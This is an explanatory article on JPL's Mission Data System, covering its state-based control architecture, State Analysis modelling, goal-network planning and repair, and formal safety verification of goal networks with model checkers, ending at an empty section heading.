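# The Mission Data System, JPL's state-based architecture for spacecraft control

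## Why JPL built it and how it represents state

The Mission Data System (MDS) is an architecture for spacecraft control software that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began developing in 1998. Operators send an MDS spacecraft goals instead of a timed list of actions. A goal is a constraint on some condition of the spacecraft over an interval of time, such as keeping a component between 10 and 20 °C for ten minutes. The project's engineers call these conditions states, and the onboard software needs an explicit record of them to find commands that will keep the constraint true. The name MDS covers the architecture, the C++ and Java software frameworks that implement it, and State Analysis, a systems engineering method for finding and modeling a system's states and deriving software requirements from them.

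### Command sequences and safe mode

MDS was an attempt to replace the command sequence, a list of timed commands that engineers prepare on the ground and the spacecraft runs in order. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes how JPL missions use these sequences to keep the spacecraft tracking Earth, fine-tune its trajectory and run its science observations. A single wrong command can switch off the radio, and a sequence that turns on too many instruments at once can leave the whole spacecraft short of power.

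Fault protection is a separate layer of software that guards against such mistakes and against failing hardware. Monitors compare readings with preset thresholds, and some require several violations in a row so that a momentary glitch does not set off a response. When a monitor trips, it starts a preprogrammed routine. These routines are on board partly because spacecraft are so far away. A round-trip signal to Cassini, JPL's Saturn orbiter, took about three hours. If a valve had failed to close while the fuel tanks were being pressurized, Morgan notes, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first bad reading reached Earth.

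The general-purpose response to a fault is safe mode, a minimal, protected configuration in which the spacecraft waits for instructions. To enter this mode, a process called "safing", the spacecraft turns off all nonessential equipment, moves to a thermally safe attitude, switches to a low-gain antenna and ends the running sequence. Cassini's engineers designed the spacecraft to stay stable for two weeks after a fault, long enough for the ground team to recover it and restart the sequence.

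All this suits a spacecraft whose near future operators can compute, but a rover's is harder to predict. Barrett, Knight and colleagues (2004) point out in *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System* that the exact time and energy a drive will take can't be known in advance, because nobody can tell how loose the ground is until the wheels are on it. Planners still have to write times into the sequence. Assuming the worst usually leaves the rover idle after it finishes early. If planners leave little margin, a slow drive breaks the sequence, and the rover may go into safe mode and wait for help from Earth. Operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers had to review the results of one sequence and write the next while the rover slept through the Martian night, on a 24.6-hour cycle that forced them to work odd hours.

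Daniel Dvorak, one of the architects of MDS, attributed the problem to information that command sequences leave out. Planners on the ground know what each activity is for, what it depends on and which limits protect the spacecraft. The commands they send include none of that knowledge, according to the abstract of Dvorak's 2008 comparison of the two approaches in *Publications*, JPL's bibliography for the project. The spacecraft therefore has no basis for checking whether an activity is succeeding.

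### The project of 1998

JPL gave the MDS team a wider brief than rover operations. JPL's *Mission Data System*, the laboratory's overview of the project, lists four problems:

- Systems engineers and software engineers described the same system in mismatched terms, and the flawed translation between them often produced defects.
- The mechanisms for operating a spacecraft were complicated, limiting and prone to error.
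- Large numbers of states interacted, and engineers validated the result piecemeal and incompletely.
- Plans for development and integration were so uncertain that teams frequently underestimated cost and schedule.

All the complaints except the one about operations concern how people design and test a spacecraft, which helps explain why the project produced an engineering method as well as flight software.

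Robert Rasmussen and Dvorak wrote much of the founding literature. Rasmussen alone wrote the 2001 paper on fault tolerance in MDS, and he co-wrote most of the main architecture papers up to 2008. Dvorak was first author of the papers that set out the architecture's themes (2000) and its treatment of state (2002). By 2006, Dvorak was JPL's principal engineer for planning and execution systems, according to the program of a workshop on ground systems, GSAW (2006).

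In May 1999, the year after MDS began, JPL engineers and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center ran a flight experiment with the same aim. The experiment, called Remote Agent, let an onboard planner, executive and fault-diagnosis program command the spacecraft Deep Space 1 (JPL, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, 1999). Ingham (2006), in *Goal-based Operations*, put Remote Agent first among NASA's steps toward operating spacecraft by goals.

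The 2000 paper by Dvorak, Rasmussen, Reeves and Sacks set out 13 themes for the architecture. They range from building subsystems out of common architectural elements, rather than the other way around, to designing interfaces that can accommodate foreseeable advances in technology. A software teacher's blog post, *Far Out Architechture* (2004), picks out several, of which the most important concern state and models. One makes system state and models the foundation of all monitoring and control. Another requires engineers to express what they know about the spacecraft in explicit models rather than bury it in program logic. For example, if a transmitter fails in the cold, that fact belongs in a model that planning and control software can share, rather than in a conditional statement in the transmitter's driver. A third theme separates the logic that determines a state from the logic that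 controls it.

The architecture also requires closed-loop control, which means comparing the actual state with the intended one and correcting the difference. Timed commands are open-loop because each one executes whether or not the previous one had its effect. A goal stays in force for its whole interval, so the software can check throughout whether the spacecraft is meeting it. *Architecture*, JPL's description of the design, describes all control behavior as closed-loop at every level.

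### One control loop

Take a heater with a current sensor in its circuit, and suppose that the present goal is for the heater to be on.

1. The sensor produces a reading. A hardware adapter, the only interface between the hardware and the control software, turns the raw signal into a measurement.
2. The estimator, the component that works out the state's value, combines this measurement with other evidence: the commands that have gone to the heater and the values of related states. If the last command was "on" and no current flows, the heater may have failed, or the sensor may have.
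3. The estimator writes its result, with a degree of certainty, into the state variable for the heater. The same state variable holds the intended value, "on".
4. The controller, the component responsible for keeping the state within its current constraint, reads both values and compares them.
5. If they differ, the controller issues a command, which passes through the hardware adapter to the heater's switch. A new reading follows and the loop begins again.

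Each state variable has exactly one component that estimates it and, if the software can control it, exactly one controller. A single estimator or controller may serve several state variables.

MDS keeps a strict boundary between the system under control, which includes the heater, the switch and the sensor, and the control system, which includes the estimator, the state variable and the controller. The design of the control system depends on models of the system under control, and a vague boundary would make those models vague. The boundary usually differs from the one between hardware and software, according to *System Engineering*, JPL's account of State Analysis. For example, Barrett and colleagues treat the files in a spacecraft's memory, which are software objects, as a state to manage, like a temperature. Sensors belong to the system under control, so their health is also a state to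 estimate.

"State variable" has two meanings in the Mission Data System. A physical state variable is an element in the engineers' model of the spacecraft, which they use in descriptions, analyses and simulations. A software state variable is part of the control system and records what that system has concluded and what its operators intend. The two can disagree. A heater may be physically stuck off while the software variable still reads "on", and the mismatch will last until the control system receives further evidence. The physical variable is also a simplification, since the real condition of a heater is more complicated than any short list of values. *Safety-Driven Model-Based System Engineering Methodology Part I* (Herring, Owens and colleagues, 2007), a joint report from MIT and JPL, describes state variables as abstractions that engineers choose because they are sufficient for the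 purpose at hand.

A software state variable stores its values on a timeline. Any component can request the value at a given moment, interpolated between recorded points if necessary, and all components that request the same moment get the same value. Some values are constants, some come from an estimator, and some are derived from other states. Timelines also hold intended values, so one structure can record both what the spacecraft did and what its operators wanted at the time.

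Recording certainty along with each value lets operators set a goal for the quality of knowledge, which the estimator must gather enough evidence to meet. For example, the software might have to establish the camera's direction to within a small angle before taking a photograph. Barrett and colleagues say a main reason for separating estimation from control is that it forces engineers to determine each state explicitly, with its certainty, before any controller acts on it. The separation also leaves a log of estimates for people on Earth to consult when something goes wrong. Wagner, Rouquette and colleagues (2012), in *An Ontology for State Analysis*, add that it promotes an objective assessment of state. A controller that did its own estimating could easily treat the command it had just sent as proof that the command had worked.

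Designers commonly did the opposite, dividing a system into loosely coupled subsystems and enclosing state variables inside the software objects for each device. Dvorak (2003), in *A comparison of two software architectural styles for space-based control systems*, called this almost an article of faith. It is good advice for most programs, but many spacecraft subsystems need the same temperature or battery charge, and if each derives its own version, the versions can drift apart. Dvorak, Rasmussen and Starbird considered this a serious problem. The abstract of their 2002 paper on state knowledge attributes several mission failures to inadequate or inconsistent representations of state, but it does not name the missions, so readers cannot check the claim against particular accidents.

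Some states, such as a spacecraft's location and orientation, make sense only in relation to another body. For these, Bennett and Rasmussen devised graph state variables, which they presented in a 2003 paper. Each node in the graph represents an object or frame of reference, and each link holds a relationship between two of them. To find where an antenna points relative to Earth, the software might combine the link from antenna to spacecraft body with the link from body to Earth. Two paths through the graph can give different answers because they rest on different evidence, and the representation allows for this. It also allows for correlated links and for changes in the graph itself, as when a lander separates from the craft that carried it.

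### State Analysis on three states

State Analysis is the procedure engineers use to decide which state variables a system needs. Herring and colleagues describe one part of it, which they call "State Discovery", as a cycle. Engineers start from an objective and name the states they must control to reach it. They model what affects those states, then identify and model the measurements that give evidence of them and the commands that change them. Each model may reveal new states, and the engineers repeat the cycle for those. When they find no more, they take the next objective.

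In an example from Barrett and colleagues, the objective is to send data to Earth, so the first state is that of the transmitter, which is either off or sending. The transmitter works only when warm, so its temperature is the second state. Controlling the temperature takes an active heater, so the third state is the heater's mode, which can be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. Engineers summarize such findings in a state effects diagram, which shows which states affect other states and measurements, and which states commands affect. Here, one arrow runs from heater to temperature and another from temperature to transmitter. Wagner and colleagues give exact rules for these diagrams: a command can only cause an effect, a measurement can only receive one, and a state variable can do both.

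The table lists answers to the method's main questions for each state. The values, effects and goals come from Barrett and colleagues, while the answers about commands and evidence are plausible for this kind of hardware.

| Question | Heater | Temperature | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What values can it take? | On, off, stuck on, stuck off | Degrees Celsius | Off, sending data |
| Which of the other states affect it? | Neither | Heater | Temperature |
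| Can a command change it directly? | Yes, unless it is stuck | No, only through the heater | Yes, if it is warm |
| What is the evidence for its value? | Circuit current, past commands, temperature trend | Temperature sensor | Power draw, past commands |
| What goals will operators or software set on it? | Be on | Stay between 10 and 20 °C | Send data for ten minutes |

Several questions on JPL's list concern failure states. Engineers must say which failures can alter the effect of a command and which can corrupt a measurement. Suppose the heater is sent the command "on" and the current sensor reads zero. Either a heater stuck off or a dead sensor would explain the reading. The estimator can use the arrow from heater to temperature to tell them apart, since a working heater should warm the transmitter. If the temperature keeps falling, "stuck off" becomes the more likely value, and the estimator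 can record it with more confidence.

This approach doesn't require a separate fault-protection layer, because "stuck off" is a value of a state variable like any other, and the loop that handles ordinary operation can handle it too. JPL presents combining normal control and fault protection as one of the architecture's main features. Whether it makes a spacecraft safer depends on the models, because the estimator can't select a failure that the engineers never listed as a possible value.

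### The cost of modeling and the case for it

The example soon grows beyond three states. The health of both sensors affects their readings, so each needs a state variable. Sunlight also warms the transmitter, and the heater depends on the power supply. Herring and colleagues wrote a sample specification for a hypothetical mission to an icy moon, in which the numbering of state variables passes 100. Each arrow between state variables needs a model, which may be a differential equation, a state chart, a table or plain text, and someone has to write and maintain it. Wagner and colleagues stress finishing the analysis of the physical system before designing the control system, so this work comes early, when a project may have little else to show.

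Tools did not make this easier for some time. Wagner and colleagues recount that engineers drew the first diagrams in PowerPoint and Visio, which had no representation of what a box or an arrow meant and could not catch violations of the method's rules. JPL then built a series of databases, beginning with a prototype in 2003. The last of them could enforce correct relationships between elements, but few systems engineers used any of them for real analysis. The databases were hard to use and took a lot of effort to build and maintain. This criticism is more credible because several of the people making it had worked on the method for years.

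Projects already do much of the work that State Analysis requires. Herring and colleagues point out that it gathers material engineers otherwise scatter across hardware requirements, failure analyses, interface documents, and dictionaries of commands and telemetry. According to its designers, the method saves more work at the handover from systems engineers to programmers. Traditionally, a systems engineer writes requirements in prose, and a programmer turns them into code, guessing at whatever the prose leaves out. In State Analysis, the models are the requirements. Each state variable, estimator, controller and hardware adapter in the models corresponds to one software component, so a reviewer can trace a requirement directly to the code that meets it.

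This structural argument is a good reason to expect fewer misunderstandings, but there is no figure for how many fewer. Programmers also still have to translate the model into code. Barrett and colleagues describe them adapting MDS to a new domain by writing C++ classes for its particular kinds of state variables and goals, and a programmer can misread a model just as they can misread a paragraph. Such a mistake should be easier to find, though, because the model and the code divide the spacecraft in the same way.

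## How goals become plans and how plans are repaired

Once engineers have modeled the states, operators run the spacecraft by setting goals on those states. JPL's *MDS Architecture* defines a goal as "a constraint on the history of state knowledge over some interval of time". The definition refers to knowledge because the software can compare a goal only with its estimate of a state. If the estimate is wrong, a failed goal can appear to have been met.

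A goal, unlike a command, stays in force for its whole interval, and the software can keep testing it against the latest estimate. *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations* (2006), the GSAW slides of a working group that Dvorak chaired, also treats flight rules and other operating limits as goals. So "keep the battery above a minimum charge" takes the same form as "send data for ten minutes", and the same software can enforce both.

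### From one request to a network

Every goal starts at one timepoint and ends at another, and the exact time of each can be left undecided within limits. A goal network consists of goals, their timepoints, and the minimum and maximum times between those timepoints. Two goals can share a timepoint, so that one begins when the other ends.

Barrett and colleagues work through a small network that uses the heater, temperature and transmitter from their modeling example. An operator asks the spacecraft to transmit data for 600 seconds, starting 6,000 seconds after a reference time. The request contains one goal and says nothing about heat. Since the transmitter works only when warm, the software has to add supporting goals, a process called elaboration. Each alternative set of supporting goals is a tactic, and here engineers have supplied one tactic for each kind of goal:

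- To transmit data, first bring the temperature to 10–20 °C, which may take from 100 to 900 seconds, and then hold it there during the transmission.
- To bring the temperature into a range, keep the heater on while it changes.
- To hold the temperature in a range, keep the heater on throughout.

The finished network has three timepoints besides the reference time. Call the start of warming A, the start of transmission B and the end of transmission C. With times in seconds after the reference time, the constraints are:

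- B = 6,000
- 100 ≤ B − A ≤ 900
- C − B = 600

Subtracting 900 and 100 from 6,000 gives the earliest and latest times for A, so the heater must start between 5,100 and 5,900 seconds. C falls at 6,600. The table shows what each state variable must do from each timepoint onward.

| Timepoint | Permitted time (seconds) | Heater | Temperature | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,100–5,900 | On | Move to 10–20 °C | Unconstrained |
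| B | 6,000 | On | Stay at 10–20 °C | Send data |
| C | 6,600 | Unconstrained | Unconstrained | Unconstrained |

In a valid plan, at least one choice of times must satisfy all the time limits, and no such choice may constrain the states in a way that contradicts the model. The plan in the table therefore has to work wherever A falls in its 800-second window.

### Building and merging

The planning software reaches this result by searching:

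1. It copies the network that is now running and makes all changes to the copy, so the spacecraft can continue under the old plan.
2. It adds the requested goal to the copy and chooses a tactic for it. The tactic may bring in more goals, which need tactics of their own. If a tactic turns out to be illegal, the software backtracks, which means that it undoes the choice and everything that followed from it, then tries the next option.
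3. It takes one state variable at a time and places the new goals on that variable's timeline. Where goals overlap, it merges them into a single constraint, the executable goal.
4. It tests whether the state can pass from each executable goal to the next. A failure in merging or in this test also causes backtracking, possibly as far as the choice of tactic.
5. It promotes the copy, which replaces the running network. If the search has run out of options, it discards the copy instead.

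At the start of the example, the temperature timeline holds one executable goal, "unconstrained", which covers all of time. The new goals cut it into pieces. Suppose another activity had already required the temperature to stay between 0 and 50 °C. The new range of 10 to 20 °C fits within that one, so the merge is legal and the stricter range applies. If the existing requirement were 0 to 5 °C, no temperature could satisfy both and the merge would be illegal. The software would then backtrack, but it would find no plan because the transmission time is fixed and there is only one tactic.

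The test of transitions checks whether each goal can follow the one before it. Warming can begin at any temperature, so "move to 10–20 °C" can follow "unconstrained". Warming ends in that range, so "stay at 10–20 °C" can come next. A tactic that left out the warming goal would fail the test, because an unconstrained transmitter could be too cold when the transmission began.

To merge two temperature ranges, MDS only has to find their overlap. State variables can also have more complex values, such as a rover's orientation or a list of the names and sizes of the files in memory. Programmers write a function for merging goals on each type. This lets MDS represent nearly anything a mission needs, but the planner can identify compatible goals only as accurately as those functions do.

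The old network keeps running while the software revises the copy, so some timepoints may pass during the search. The scheduler must not place a new timepoint before one that has already passed. Otherwise, promoting the copy could abruptly change the constraints in force at that moment.

### Firing the timepoints

The software executes the plan by firing the timepoints. Firing a timepoint fixes its time at the present moment, ends the goals that lead up to it and sends the next executable goals to the controllers and estimators. It also changes which goals the software monitors for failure. A timepoint fires once its time limits allow it and the goals that follow are ready to start. If those goals are still not ready when its window ends, it fires anyway.

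In the example, the software sets an alarm for 5,100 seconds and does no further work on timing until then. When the alarm goes off, both goals that follow A can start immediately, so A fires and the heater comes on. Firing A at the earliest permitted time leaves the most room for recovery if something goes wrong, though the heater may run longer than it needs to. A second alarm fires B at 6,000 seconds and a third fires C at 6,600. After that, all three states are unconstrained, but their controllers remain active and default to prudent behavior, which for the transmitter means staying off.

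B fires at 6,000 seconds even if the transmitter has only reached 5 °C, because the operator fixed the time. The goal to stay at 10–20 °C then fails as soon as it starts, and the software has to respond.

### Six responses to a failed goal

Barrett and colleagues list six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. Delay the failed goal and the goals that support it.
2. Delay the goal that the failed goal supports, moving farther up the network if necessary.
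3. Elaborate the failed goal again and reschedule.
4. Elaborate again the goal that it supports, moving farther up if necessary.
5. Remove the operator's request that gave rise to the failed goal.
6. Remove all requests and enter safe mode.

The default response to a failed goal starts by elaborating the goal again and skips both kinds of delay, although delay comes first in the paper's worked example. Engineers can write a different response for any goal.

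In that example, the heater spontaneously switches off at 5,400 seconds. The software can't delay the goal "heater on" alone, because it has to coincide with the warming goal it supports. It can delay both goals together, because A may fall as late as 5,900 seconds. Moving A to just after 5,400 leaves nearly 600 seconds for warming, and the controller tries the heater again. If the heater is stuck off, the retry will also fail and the software will need another response.

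If the heater switches off at 5,910 seconds, only 90 seconds remain before the transmission, and the tactic requires at least 100 for warming. The software can't delay the heater, the warming goal or the transmission, whose start the operator fixed. Elaborating the goals again doesn't help, since each has only one tactic. The remaining choices are to drop the request or enter safe mode. The heater may have been on for 810 seconds by then, and the transmitter may already be warm. But the limits in the example are fixed, so the scheduler rejects the plan regardless of the actual temperature.

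Suppose engineers have also supplied a second tactic for transmitting, an emergency version that sends data at low bandwidth and sets no goals on temperature. When the software elaborates the request again with this tactic, the new network leaves the heater and temperature unconstrained and schedules the transmission from 6,000 to 6,600 seconds at the lower rate. The operator gets some of the data instead of none. Engineers have to devise the emergency version before launch or send it up later, because the software can choose among tactics but can't create new ones.

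The 2004 software never retried a request after dropping it. The team planned to keep dropped requests on a list and retry them in order of priority when another request failed or a monitor detected spare time or power. The software would delete a request from the list once its deadline had passed.

### Fault tolerance as part of ordinary control

These repairs repeat parts of the original search. The software delays a goal by revising a scheduling choice, and elaborates it again by revising a choice of tactic. It removes a request when it can find no plan that includes it, which is the same reason it would have refused the request at the outset. The component that elaborated each goal stays in memory until the goal is over so that the software can make these repairs.

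*Goal-Based Fault Tolerance for Spacecraft Systems* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2002) explains that earlier designs assumed faults serious enough to interrupt a sequence would be infrequent. That assumption is weak for a rover on unfamiliar ground, which may fall behind schedule even when nothing is broken. Rasmussen (2001), in *Goal-Based Fault Tolerance for Space Systems Using the Mission Data System*, argued that fault tolerance had to become an intrinsic feature of operations, with actions derived "by reasoning, not by edict". MDS therefore treats a slow drive and a failed heater as threats to a goal, and its software can respond to both in the same way.

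Rasmussen's case is persuasive for vehicles that face constant uncertainty. It is weaker for an orbiter that spends months in predictable conditions, where a separate fault-protection layer seldom has to act. A separate layer can also respond when the software that runs the plan is defective. In MDS, a defect in the scheduler could ruin both the plan and its repair. The old network also stays in effect until the software promotes a new one, so the spacecraft may continue with a failing plan while the search runs.

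### Speed on a rover

Search time therefore matters. Barrett and colleagues ran experiments on Rocky 7, a JPL research rover, and on a simulation of it. In the simplest experiment, the rover waits five seconds, turns 90°, drives forward three meters and parks. The plan has three main goals and five timepoints, which elaboration turns into constraints on 54 interacting state variables.

The planning components took turns on a single thread, separate from the threads that ran estimation and control, so a slow search would not have stopped the control loops. The team measured how long each component spent processing its message queue on each turn. In simulation on a 3.06 GHz Linux workstation, every turn took less than a third of a second.

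The result measures speed on a simple task, with one activity at a time and no reported repair. A third of a second on that workstation is about a billion processor cycles, which would take about five seconds on a computer running at 200 million cycles per second. Barrett and colleagues described their search method as the simplest and least informed available. Such a search can slow down sharply as tactics and possible orderings multiply, so the figure is a poor guide to how MDS would perform on a full mission. The team was still measuring memory and processor use on the Rocky rovers and working out how much larger the model for the Mars Science Laboratory rover would be.

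### States or actions

Most planners of the time worked with actions. To plan a transmission, such a planner might add the action "warm the transmitter" to make the transmission possible. Elaboration in MDS also adds supporting goals, but these often have to hold at the same time as the goal they support, as when the heater stays on during a transmission.

Barrett and colleagues claim two advantages for planning with constraints on states. First, activities combine easily, whereas the action-based systems the team reviewed had trouble combining overlapping ones. If two experiments need the same component warm at the same time, the scheduler merges their temperature ranges. Second, the planner and the controllers use the same description of what should happen. Action-based systems commonly describe an action one way for planning and another way for execution, and the two descriptions can disagree.

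Ingham points out that the planner, executive and diagnosis program in Remote Agent, the 1999 experiment on Deep Space 1, each needed a separate representation of the spacecraft. This was a weakness because a sound plan could fail in execution if, for example, the planner's model allowed 100 seconds for warming and the executive's script waited only 60. Ingham also says that separate representations let each program reason at the level of detail that suited its job. The argument for a single representation is good, but it comes from JPL engineers and rests on comparing designs. Barrett and colleagues don't report a trial in which MDS and an action-based system performed the same task.

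The designers of MDS acknowledge that some behavior involves several states at once and doesn't divide neatly into constraints on each. For example, a rover that avoids hazards as it drives has to coordinate its cameras and wheels from moment to moment, and an "avoid hazards while driving" action might seem a more natural way to describe this. MDS handles such cases through delegation, in which one controller accepts constraints directly from another. The planner can set a goal for the drive as a whole and leave the controllers to coordinate the details.

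NASA Tech Briefs' *State Analysis Database Tool* (2006) describes delegation as a mechanism for reactive coordination, as opposed to coordination planned in advance by the software, and gives rover driving and attitude control as uses for it. This answers the objection but makes the scheme less simple. The constraints that controllers exchange during a drive don't pass through the scheduler, so its checks on merging and transitions don't cover them.

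### Side effects and the power margin

Elaboration starts from a request and adds goals on the states that make it possible, but it can miss the plan's side effects on other states. For example, the heater and the transmitter both use power, but no tactic for transmitting data includes it. In 2004 the scheduler did not yet account for such side effects, and the team listed this ability among its most pressing needs.

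The proposed solution adds a fourth state variable, the power margin, with a goal of keeping it at 4 watts or more. The heater draws 10 watts and the transmitter 25. In the example, the margin is 30 watts during warming and 5 during transmission, when the heater is also on, so 40 watts are available when both are off. The plan meets the goal with 1 watt to spare. An instrument that drew another 3 watts during transmission would violate the goal, and a scheduler that ignored side effects would not detect the violation.

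The scheduler calculates the power margin from the goals on other state variables at the same moment, so it must schedule the heater and transmitter first, following the arrows of the state effects diagram. Such an order exists only if the arrows never form a loop. Physical effects can form one, because a heater drains the battery and a flat battery stops the heater.

Repair is harder. Suppose the margin falls to 2 watts during the transmission. The monitor detects that the power goal has failed, but the heater, the transmitter or the power supply could be responsible. The milder responses move from a failed goal to the goal it supports, but no such link connects the power goal to the goals that use power. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the easiest and safest response was to remove all requests and enter a safe state, so their design used this drastic response for shared resources,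 although the other five responses were meant to make it less common.

Later versions of MDS dealt with part of this problem by predicting failures. NASA Tech Briefs (2012) describes a feature called real-time projection, which repeatedly checks the rest of a plan as the spacecraft carries it out. On a lunar rover, for example, it could warn that the battery would run too low later in a drive, while the astronauts still had time to change their route. Previous versions had responded only after a goal failed. An early warning leaves more options, but the crew or the software still has to decide which activity to give up.

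## Checking a plan for safety before it runs

Real-time projection can warn a crew during a drive, but operators would also like to know, before anyone sends the goals, that no combination of failures can lead the plan into danger. The designers of MDS claimed that their architecture made such questions easier to answer. In an abstract in JPL's bibliography, Wagner, Dvorak and colleagues (2010) attribute much of the risk of automation to weak architecture, which leads to designs that are hard to understand, analyze and verify, and they propose control by goals as the remedy. Because MDS has explicit states and goals, an analyst can describe a danger, such as "moving while the position sensors are off", in the same terms as the plan and then look for it.

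The claim covers both monitoring a plan during execution and proving it safe beforehand. Proof is much harder because it has to cover every run that the models allow, while monitoring deals only with what is happening or about to happen on one run.

### Many paths through one plan

A command sequence has essentially one path, with exits to safe mode, and engineers can rehearse it in a simulator. A goal network can change tactics whenever a goal fails, and several goals may be active at once. Five simultaneous goals with three tactics each could have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of tactics, and a fault could move the spacecraft from one combination to another at any time. Simulations sample only some of the resulting paths. In the 2009 Caltech thesis *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems*, Braman argued that this complexity kept goal networks out of real applications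 because the added risk of an unverified control program was often hard to justify.

Braman's solution was to translate the goal network into a hybrid automaton, a mathematical model that switches between discrete modes, called locations, while quantities change continuously within each. The thesis gives the example of a drone that flies to a point and holds its position there. Its automaton has three locations: "fly fast", "fly slowly" and "hold position". The distance covered increases in both flying locations, but at different rates. A change in sensor health switches the drone between the two flying locations, and arrival switches it to "hold position" and starts a timer.

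A model checker searches the reachable states of a model for any that break a stated rule. It starts from the initial conditions and follows every permitted change. If the search is complete and finds no unsafe state, no run of the model can reach one. Continuous quantities have too many values to list, so HyTech and PHAVer, the two existing checkers that Braman used, work with whole ranges at a time. They require simple dynamics, such as a distance that grows at a rate between fixed limits.

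### From goal network to automaton

The conversion works as follows:

1. Expand every tactic of every goal, including those the software would normally hold in reserve, and number the timepoints.
2. Group together the goals that are active between each pair of consecutive timepoints.
3. In each group, find every set of goals that can run together. A supporting goal needs its parent goal and the other goals in its tactic, and two tactics for the same goal can't run at once.
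4. Merge the constraints in each set and discard any set that contradicts itself. Each remaining set becomes a location.
5. Add the transitions. Completing a goal leads to the next group, while a failure leads to another location in the same group or to safe mode.
6. Build a separate automaton for each state that affects the choice of tactics but that the software can't directly command, such as the health of a sensor.
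7. List the unsafe conditions and run the model checker.

In one of Braman's small examples, a rover chooses between two routes while its speed limit depends on the health of its sensors. At that stage, three tactics for the route and three for the speed give nine combinations. Four are contradictory because they pair a tactic for poor sensors with one that requires better sensors. The other five become locations.

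Braman proved that the automaton built from the goals is equivalent to the goal network, meaning that each run of one corresponds to a run of the other. So if the model checker finds the automaton safe, the network is safe too, and any dangerous path it finds also exists in the network.

The proof requires the timepoints to fire in a fixed order, although the time between them can vary. It also assumes that a new tactic replaces a failed one immediately. MDS instead keeps the failed tactic running while it searches for a new plan, which can take several time steps. Braman argued that continuing with a failed tactic defeats the purpose of having a safer one, and that designers could build in the faster response. The theorem still applies to a modified version of MDS, and the difference had already mattered in an earlier experiment.

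### A robot with two destinations

In *Safety Verification of a Fault Tolerant Reconfigurable Autonomous Goal-Based Robotic Control System*, Braman, Murray and Wagner (2007) programmed a task in MDS and ran it on a simulated robot. The robot's sensors were GPS, a laser rangefinder and wheel odometry. The robot had to drive to a checkpoint and then to one of two destinations. The path to the preferred destination was narrow, and the robot could take it only if its sensors were in good overall health. The path to the other was wider and required only fair health.

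The team made each sensor fail or degrade at five points in the task. Faults in the rangefinder and odometry did not stop the robot from reaching the preferred destination. When the GPS failed or degraded before the robot started down the narrow path, the software normally re-elaborated the goal and sent the robot to the alternative destination. When the GPS failed or degraded on the narrow path, the robot stopped and entered safe mode, as the designers intended.

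In one run, the GPS fault came before the narrow path, but re-elaboration came too late to change the next goal. The robot started the goal of reaching the preferred destination. When that goal failed, the robot went into safe mode, although it could have gone to the alternative.

The team also converted the plan into automata and gave HyTech four unsafe regions to look for:

- being in safe mode with sensors in good health;
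- driving to the checkpoint in poor health;
- driving to the preferred destination in less than good health;
- driving to the alternative destination in poor health.

HyTech found that none of the four regions was reachable, regardless of the thresholds at which health dropped from good to fair and from fair to poor. In the late run, however, the goal of driving to the preferred destination was active, at least briefly, after the GPS fault had reduced the robot's health, which appears to match one of those regions. The automaton could not reproduce this because the team had synchronized each drop in health with the robot's response. The check therefore supports the plan's logic but doesn't show that the MDS software responds quickly enough to follow it.

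### Too many states to search

Braman's thesis applied the method to larger plans, including one for a rover that had to follow a path using GPS, a laser sensor and an inertial unit. The inertial unit measures motion and has to stay within a temperature range. The plan had 12 state variables and 21 goals that called for control. The conversion software produced 38 locations in under five seconds, but combining them with the possible values of health, temperature and sun angle gave over 200,000 discrete states.

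PHAVer could not search this model without approximating it. Braman reduced it to 3,726 states, partly by removing the position of the sun and letting the laser sensor's health change at random instead. PHAVer then checked the plan one group at a time against two rules: the rover must not move while the inertial unit is off and the GPS is degraded, and it must not drive forward while the sun is shining directly into the laser sensor.

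The check found that the plan could break the rules. Braman corrected it by adding a tactic to the speed limit, and the revised plan passed. The correction stops the rover in more situations than necessary, but the check found a real flaw before any rover had run the plan. The check required a good deal of manual simplification, and a mistake there could have hidden a danger.

The other large example was a lighter-than-air craft exploring Titan, Saturn's largest moon. It would be as far from Earth as Cassini was, so it would have to handle many faults on its own. Its plan combined flying to an area, mapping the surface, managing power, observing unexpected events and controlling altitude. The conversion took just under five hours and produced 544 locations, even though Braman had simplified the problem by allowing only one condition to change at a time. Nine state variables governed the choice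 of tactics, and their 4,608 possible combinations of values, multiplied by the 544 locations, gave more than 2.5 million discrete states. PHAVer could not complete the check, though Braman acknowledged that it might have done so with further simplification.

### A tactic for every situation

Braman then changed how the plan was designed. In a network with what the thesis calls state-based transitions, every possible combination of the relevant conditions has a tactic, and only those conditions determine which tactic applies. One speed limit in the thesis did not meet this requirement. Its three tactics depended on sensor health and on how uncertain the rover was about its position, but none covered good health with high uncertainty or poor health with low uncertainty. If either combination occurred, the current tactic would fail and nothing would determine the next one.

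A program called SBT Checker finds these gaps. Braman proved that a whole network has state-based transitions if each top-level goal has them and the goals' control constraints are compatible. Designers can therefore check one top-level goal at a time and get an answer almost immediately.

The same property makes the safety check easier. If each condition can eventually change from any of its values to any other, every location in a group is reachable from every other, so the checker doesn't need to trace the paths between them. InVeriant, the model checker Braman wrote for these networks, lists the locations and looks for any that match an unsafe condition. It searches for a path only when the unsafe condition involves a quantity such as battery charge, which changes gradually and at a rate that depends on what the craft is doing.

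For the Titan craft, Braman set two rules. Power must not fall below 10%, and when visibility is low and the craft's position is uncertain, it must not fly below the height that clears all terrain. SBT Checker found that the plan had no altitude tactic for the case in which the rangefinder was healthy, the cameras were usable and sunlight was strong, but visibility was low and position uncertainty was high. Braman added a tactic that kept the craft high enough to clear the terrain.

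InVeriant then found that the craft could run low on power. The charge could drop below 50%, then below 30%, and keep falling toward the 10% limit in a strong, unfavorable wind with little sunlight. Braman added a tactic that lets the craft drift at its maximum altitude when power is low and sunlight is weak, and the revised plan passed. InVeriant took about 15 minutes to build more than 600 locations and about two minutes to check them.

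SBT Checker had not flagged the power goal because that goal had a tactic for every situation, even though one of the tactics was a bad choice. Designers therefore need both programs. InVeriant took 17 minutes where PHAVer failed, but it gains its speed by accepting only plans with a particular structure. Braman also developed the tool and the Titan example together, and called for more tests on complex problems.

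### When the estimates are wrong

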